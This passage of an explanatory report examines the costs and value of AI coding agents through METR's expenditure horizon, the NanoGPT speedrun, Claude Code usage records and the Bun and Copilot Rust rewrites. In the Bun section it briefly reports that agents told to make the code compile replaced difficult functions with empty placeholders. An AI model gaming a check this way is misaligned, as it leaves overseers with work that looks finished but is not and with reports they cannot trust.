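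Some buyers might pay more than the human wage for an agent's work. Valuing all work at a constant hourly wage implies that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, an assumption that a commenter in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* objects to. An agent that can finish a whole project may be worth much more than one that can only do the same number of hours in separate pieces. Agents could therefore still be worth buying even if their cost rose relative to that of human labour.

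Cheap attempts do less to make very long tasks affordable. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, combines inference costs with Ord's half-life model. If one attempt costs a fraction *r* of the human cost, then for a task of length *t* and an agent with a 50% horizon of *h*:

**cost per success ÷ human cost = *r* × 2^(*t* ÷ *h*)**

The human cost grows in proportion to length while the agent's cost per success grows exponentially, so there is a sharp limit to the length at which the agent is worth using. The table gives this break-even length as a multiple of the horizon. The last column replaces the half-life model with Hamilton's curve, with a shape of 0.6:

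| Cost of one attempt, as a share of human cost | Half-life model | Hamilton's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.1 | 15 |
| 0.3% | 8.4 | 35 |
| 3%, plus 10% for checking | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.3%, plus 10% for checking | 3.3 | 7.2 |

In the half-life model, making attempts ten times cheaper extends the limit from 5.1 horizons to 8.4, and doubling the horizon extends it further. If each attempt also needs a check that costs a tenth of the human price, cheaper inference barely extends the limit. Ord made a similar point in reply to Stakenborg, saying that Hamilton's curve makes repeated attempts more practical but that the cost of human checking may then set the limit.

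All of these multiples are probably too high, because they assume independent attempts.

### The expenditure horizon

Pass-or-fail tests suit work that is either finished or not. In much engineering and research, the goal is instead to improve something as much as possible, and more money usually buys at least a little more improvement. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for this kind of work called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, with the agent doing better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones.

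The measure assumes that agents find the easy gains cheaply and then slow down, while people keep making progress at a steadier rate. The figures below are invented, with a human cost of $2,500 for each 1% improvement:

| Agent spending | Agent's improvement | Human cost of the same improvement | Saving from using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.8% | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| $1,500 | 1.1% | $2,750 | $1,250 |
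| $3,000 | 1.2% | $3,000 | $0 |
| $10,000 | 1.4% | $3,500 | −$6,500 |

The expenditure horizon in this table is $3,000, but a sensible buyer would spend only $500 on the agent and then switch to people. At that point the agent has saved the most money compared with a person, $1,500. METR defines this largest gap as the expenditure saving in a separate note.

Running the agent again from the improved version would not save another $1,500. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run would have little left to find.

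### Results from the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. These took about 142 hours and produced a combined speedup of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1% speedup. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58% to match the contributors' figures. This gave about 16 hours per 1% speedup since early 2025. At $150 per hour, that comes to $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

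The true cost could be much higher. One contributor described about 500 further hours of thinking and discussion, which would add 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records. The estimate also leaves out the research behind borrowed ideas.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to speed up training, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each agent had 32 H100s for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster.

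These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes the horizon by a factor of 59 to 120. This is because the agents' curves are nearly flat at high spending, so a small change in the slope of the human line moves the crossing point a long way. The size of the agents' improvement is more reliable than the dollar figure.

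Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and tokens for the rest. Even if tokens had been ten times cheaper, the total cost would have fallen by only 9–27%. METR thinks its harness encouraged wasteful experiments because the agents had constant access to so many chips. A better harness would make the same discoveries cheaper, but METR doubts it would raise the maximum speedup or greatly change the horizons.

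METR included the cost of experiments in its estimate for the agents but not for the humans. The omission is probably small. The two contributors each spent about $3,000–4,000 on computing for 25 records between them, or roughly $280 per record, compared with about $3,600 of labour.

Training times vary from run to run, which made the agents look better than they were. An agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will often keep one that was fast by chance, and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. METR did at least 40 reruns of every solution with claimed progress, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared.

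The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting into the project. At METR's rate, people could have produced those gains for about $2,250 and $1,250 respectively. The rejected changes included stopping as soon as the model reached the target, which is useful for little beyond this contest. The maintainer was more impressed by GPT-5.5's redesign of the program's data loading, which the agent found by studying where the program spent its time.

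METR started earlier runs from a 2024 record, but the models had already learned some of the later improvements in training. For the main runs, METR chose a much newer starting point, and no model showed signs of having learned about later records. But that starting point already included some work by AI, which may have left fewer easy gains for the agents to find.

The speedrun is also a narrow test. In an earlier note, METR (2026) warns that training a model with 124 million parameters probably differs greatly from training one with more than 100 billion. The record of successful ideas omits people's and agents' failed attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the low horizons don't describe the best agents of late 2026.

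### When agents win at every budget, and when people use them

The expenditure horizon cannot be calculated if agents do better than people at every budget, because the two curves never cross. It is also unstable if the curves are nearly parallel. In such cases METR suggests dividing the human cost of a fixed result by the agent's cost, which is the inverse of the cost ratio. This works even when agents do better at every budget, but the answer may depend on the result chosen. In the invented example, a person costs four times as much as the agent for an improvement of 0.8%, but the same as the agent for 1.2%.

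None of these comparisons covers a person working with an agent, which METR calls hybrid optimisation. A person could choose promising ideas, stop wasteful experiments and leave routine tuning to the agent, so the pair might do better than either alone at every budget. METR drew a hypothetical curve for this case but has not measured it on the speedrun. It notes that people have sometimes done worse with AI help than without it.

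GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of professional tasks, comes somewhat closer to such a measure. Its cost estimates cover producing the model's work, having an expert review it and having a person redo the failures, and they account for how often the model's work is good enough. But they still assign each job to one worker at a time. To measure the hybrid case properly, METR would want an experiment comparing people with and without AI assistance, but it says such an experiment is difficult to organise.

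## Records of agents in real use

Time horizons and expenditure horizons measure what agents can do alone, but in practice people usually work alongside them. Records of real use cover this joint work, though they are harder to interpret than experiments because users choose which tasks to hand over, how much to spend and when to step in.

### How long agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It measures each turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes.

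The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent with more ambitious tasks, and the product kept improving. Turn length is also a poor measure of work done, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and parallel subagents shorten the turn further.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, so some of what Claude achieved depended on its user's knowledge.

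Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, so closer supervision probably didn't produce the gain. But the staff also got newer models, better tools and more practice over those four months, and the records aren't enough to separate the effects of these changes or to determine how much more compute each task used.

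The data end in early 2026, before Anthropic released its Fable models, so the longest turns are probably longer now. In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, which ran to April 2026, average use of Claude Code was 20 hours per week. That figure measures how much people use the tool, which is only weak evidence of how long it works unaided.

### How much token use varies

Most users do a task only once, so the best evidence on variation between runs comes from benchmarks. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. An agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a multi-turn chat about code. Most of the agent's tokens were input, because it kept rereading its history. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they studied more closely, cached input was the largest cost in every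 phase of the work, despite its low price per token.

One run of a task could use up to 30 times as many total tokens as another run of the same task. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

For a given issue, the second-cheapest run succeeded slightly more often than the cheapest, but more expensive runs showed no clear further gain. Agents in the more expensive runs kept reopening and re-editing the same files. This is compatible with AISI's finding that larger token budgets help. Raising the limit lets an agent continue when it still has something useful to try, but among runs with the same limit, a high token count is often a sign that the agent got lost.

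Agents also used more tokens when they failed than when they succeeded. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on issues that every model failed than on issues that every model solved. For GPT-5 the difference was less than half a million, so comparing the two only on solved issues would understate GPT-5's advantage in token use.

The number of tokens an agent will use on a single task is hard to predict. Experts estimated how long each issue would take a developer, but about 7% of the issues they put at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average issue they put at over an hour. The models' predictions of their own token use were also poor. Their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate.

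A company that runs many tasks can budget more easily than one that runs a few. If the cost of a run typically varies by a third around its average, the total for 100 independent runs varies by only about 3%. The same variation makes small trials unreliable. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared tidy and messy versions of the same code, with ten runs of each task on each version. The effect of tidy code ranged from 47% fewer input tokens to 44% more, with a median of 4.5% fewer. According to the study, a difference of about 10% on one task may be noise.

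Some of the variation comes from how people write their requests. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%, so the full specification saved about 23%. On a task that would otherwise cost $10, that is $2.30, which pays for 69 seconds of an engineer's time at $120 per hour. Writing a detailed specification just to save tokens therefore makes sense only for large or recurring tasks, though it may also improve the result.

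### Why bills rise while tokens get cheaper

A user's total spending is:

**spending = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token**

A lower price per token reduces the bill only if total token use grows by a smaller factor than the price falls. Suppose a developer replaces 20 short chats about code per day with five agent tasks. By Bai and colleagues' ratio, each task uses 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat, so the developer's daily token use rises 300-fold. Even if each token costs a tenth as much as before, the bill rises 30-fold.

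The developer may still be getting good value, because an agent that fixes five bugs does more than a chatbot that answers 20 questions. A bill could be rising because the tasks are larger, because there are more of them, or because replacing each hour of human work takes more compute. To distinguish these causes, a company would need to record how long its agents' tasks would have taken people, which ordinary billing records don't include.

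### Two large rewrites

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents did this in 11 days, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5:

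1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, had agents record the rules in two reference files, and tried the process on three source files.
2. Agents translated all 1,448 files. For each change, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections.
3. The same kind of loop worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, and then through failing tests until the whole test suite passed on six platforms.

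Sumner monitored the agents for most of that time. Early on, they disrupted one another's work with version-control commands. Later, when told to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. Sumner corrected the instructions each time instead of repairing the code by hand.

The work used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 72 billion of cached input and 690 million of output. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices. Cached input made up 92% of the tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the same tokens would cost about $89,000, excluding any charge for cache writes. Without a cache, they would cost about $651,000.

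Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. At $120 per hour, their work would have cost roughly $720,000, so the $165,000 spent on the agents was about 23% as much. This share is well above the 3% median in the reanalysis of METR's data, but within the range of 15–54% for people who already know a project. The Bun figure leaves out Sumner's time and depends on a guess about work that nobody did. Sumner also says that the team would never have spent a year on it, so the $165,000 was additional spending, not a saving on salaries.

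No single agent had to stay on task for 11 days. Up to 64 worked at once, each on a file or a batch of errors. If all 64 had run throughout, they would have worked a combined 17,000 hours or so, nearly three times the 6,000 hours Sumner estimated the work would take people. The project was quick because the agents worked in parallel, so it is weak evidence about how long one agent can work on a single problem.

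GitHub's rewrite was of a similar size. Its Copilot runtime is the harness behind several of the company's coding products, and Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led its move from TypeScript to Rust. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, summarises Toub's account of the cost and time:

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| New Rust code | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
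| Duration | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Token cost | $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| Main engineer's time | Most of 11 days | About three weeks |
| Estimated time without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one to two years |

The token cost per line was similar, at about 21 cents for Bun and 15 cents for GitHub, although GitHub's project took nine times as long. GitHub replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the project, while Sumner replaced everything at once, so the difference in duration probably reflects how each team organised the work more than what its models could do.

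GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the work and built the bindings that connect the runtime to other programming languages. Nobody read all the new code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, or proposed code changes, which implies an average of more than 6,000 lines each. With changes that large, the reviewers must have relied heavily on automated tests.

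Neither project shows how much of the result came from the model. Sumner had a new model, a new Claude Code feature for coordinating many agents, a large token budget and years of experience with Bun. The programmer Willison (2026) calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and a less expert user with the same model and budget might have failed. Nobody seems to have tested this fairly by repeating part of the rewrite with an older model, a smaller budget or less supervision, changing one at a time.

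### Why existing tests mattered

Checking the work is unusually easy in a rewrite because the old program already defines what the new one should do, so the agents don't have to guess what users want. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both the old and new versions. They made more than a million individual checks on each platform.

The tests also gave the agents a way to repair their errors. Sumner's agents began with code that did not work at all. Two days after the first full test run, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

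The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take 18 or more, because colleagues keep adding features to the old program that the new one must then copy. An 11-day rewrite has the further advantage of leaving little time for this. Such delays also suggest that estimates of how long people would take, such as Sumner's, may be too low.

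The new version passed every test but still had bugs that the old one did not. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, cases where something that used to work stopped working, all of which the team has since fixed. In one, the agents translated a Zig check into a Rust check that looked almost the same. But Rust removes that kind of check from the finished product, along with any code inside it, so a feature that worked in test builds failed for users. Engineer's Codex notes that agents miss this sort of undocumented behaviour.

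Sumner reports that the rewritten version fixes 128 bugs, runs 2–5% faster in several tests and has been part of Claude Code since June 2026. These are the developer's own measurements, and some of the improvement came from further work the team did after the translation.

New software has no old version to check against. OpenAI describes a project in which three engineers directed Codex for five months, starting from an empty repository, and produced about a million lines of code. The Bun rewrite added a similar number of lines with one engineer in 11 days, so the new project took roughly 40 times as much human time per line. The lack of a specification probably explains some of that difference, but OpenAI also began with GPT-5, a much older model, and its engineers had to decide what to build. Lines of code are a poor measure of value, since a better design often needs fewer of them.

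### What success stories leave out

Companies tend to publish accounts of projects that worked. Engineer's Codex also mentions rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, some still under way, but no abandoned ones. The number of abandoned rewrites is unknown, but if three other teams had each spent $165,000 on a rewrite like Bun's and given up, the cost per completed rewrite would be $660,000, close to the $720,000 estimate for human engineers.

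The companies also have an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic owns Bun, GitHub sells Copilot and OpenAI sells Codex. This affects which projects they write about, though it doesn't make their figures wrong.

Records that include rejected work are more informative. Microsoft reports that over ten months, developers of its .NET software used Copilot's coding agent to open 878 pull requests in one repository and merged 535 of them, or 61%. Some of the other 343 may still have been open, but others had taken up reviewers' time without adding anything to the product. The merge rate still doesn't measure how well the agent works by itself, because developers chose suitable tasks for it and could ask for corrections before merging.

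Lower costs also change which projects people consider. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) compares GitHub's rewrite with an earlier move of the blogging program DasBlog to a newer framework, for which Downie would have welcomed the same help. Projects taken on only because agents made them cheap may be worth less, on average, than those people would have done anyway. If so, an estimate of what the work would have cost by hand overstates its value.

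### Comparing finished work with human standards

The Remote Labor Index avoids some of this selection because its designers choose the projects. It gives agents freelance jobs that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

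A 16-fold rise in 13 months is strong evidence that agents can finish more paid work. Human supervision probably didn't cause the rise, because the agents have to deliver the projects themselves. But a success rate doesn't show how much of the gain came from spending more on each project, and Fable's score came from a setting that uses more compute. Measuring that share would require scores for old and new models at several fixed costs per project. A client would still have to check each result, because well over half fell short of the professional's work.

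Epoch AI applied a stricter standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model did any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. This difference between contractors and employees resembles the gap METR found between contractors and people who already know a project.

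GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. They would be interchangeable in a price record based on that index.

The models' weaknesses also suggest limits to what extra compute can do. On research tasks they tended to rely on their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent that misjudges quality this way can't reliably pick its best result, even with a larger budget. The test covers one organisation's tasks and depends on its staff's judgement. It also compares models at a single date, so it can't show whether the newest ones improved through training or through higher spending.

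### More code than finished products

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share the company later reverted did not rise.

The stable share of reverted changes is reassuring, but the number of reverted changes still doubled. The share also doesn't account for working code that nobody needed. The company's target gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, which would raise the count without adding anything. Developers directed the AI throughout, so the result describes people and tools together. It can't show whether a better model, more tokens or the order itself made the difference.

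According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

One explanation is that writing code is only part of producing a release. If coding takes up a share *w* of the work and becomes *k* times faster while everything else stays the same, the overall speedup is:

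**speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *w* + *w* ÷ *k*)**

A 180% rise in coding activity corresponds to a *k* of 2.8. If coding were about 36% of the work, releases would then rise by 30%. At that share, even instant and free coding would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. The calculation is only illustrative, since more activity is not the same as faster work and 180% is the top of a range.

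Alternatively, each release might contain more improvements than before, or much of the extra code might be of little use. The weak growth in downloads fits the second explanation better, but downloads also depend on how much software people want, and a more reliable version of an existing program may not attract new users. Like the pull request study, these totals don't show how much developers spent on inference or how closely they supervised the agents' work. But they suggest that further gains in finished software will depend partly on whether agents can take over reviewing and testing, as they did for most of the Bun rewrite.
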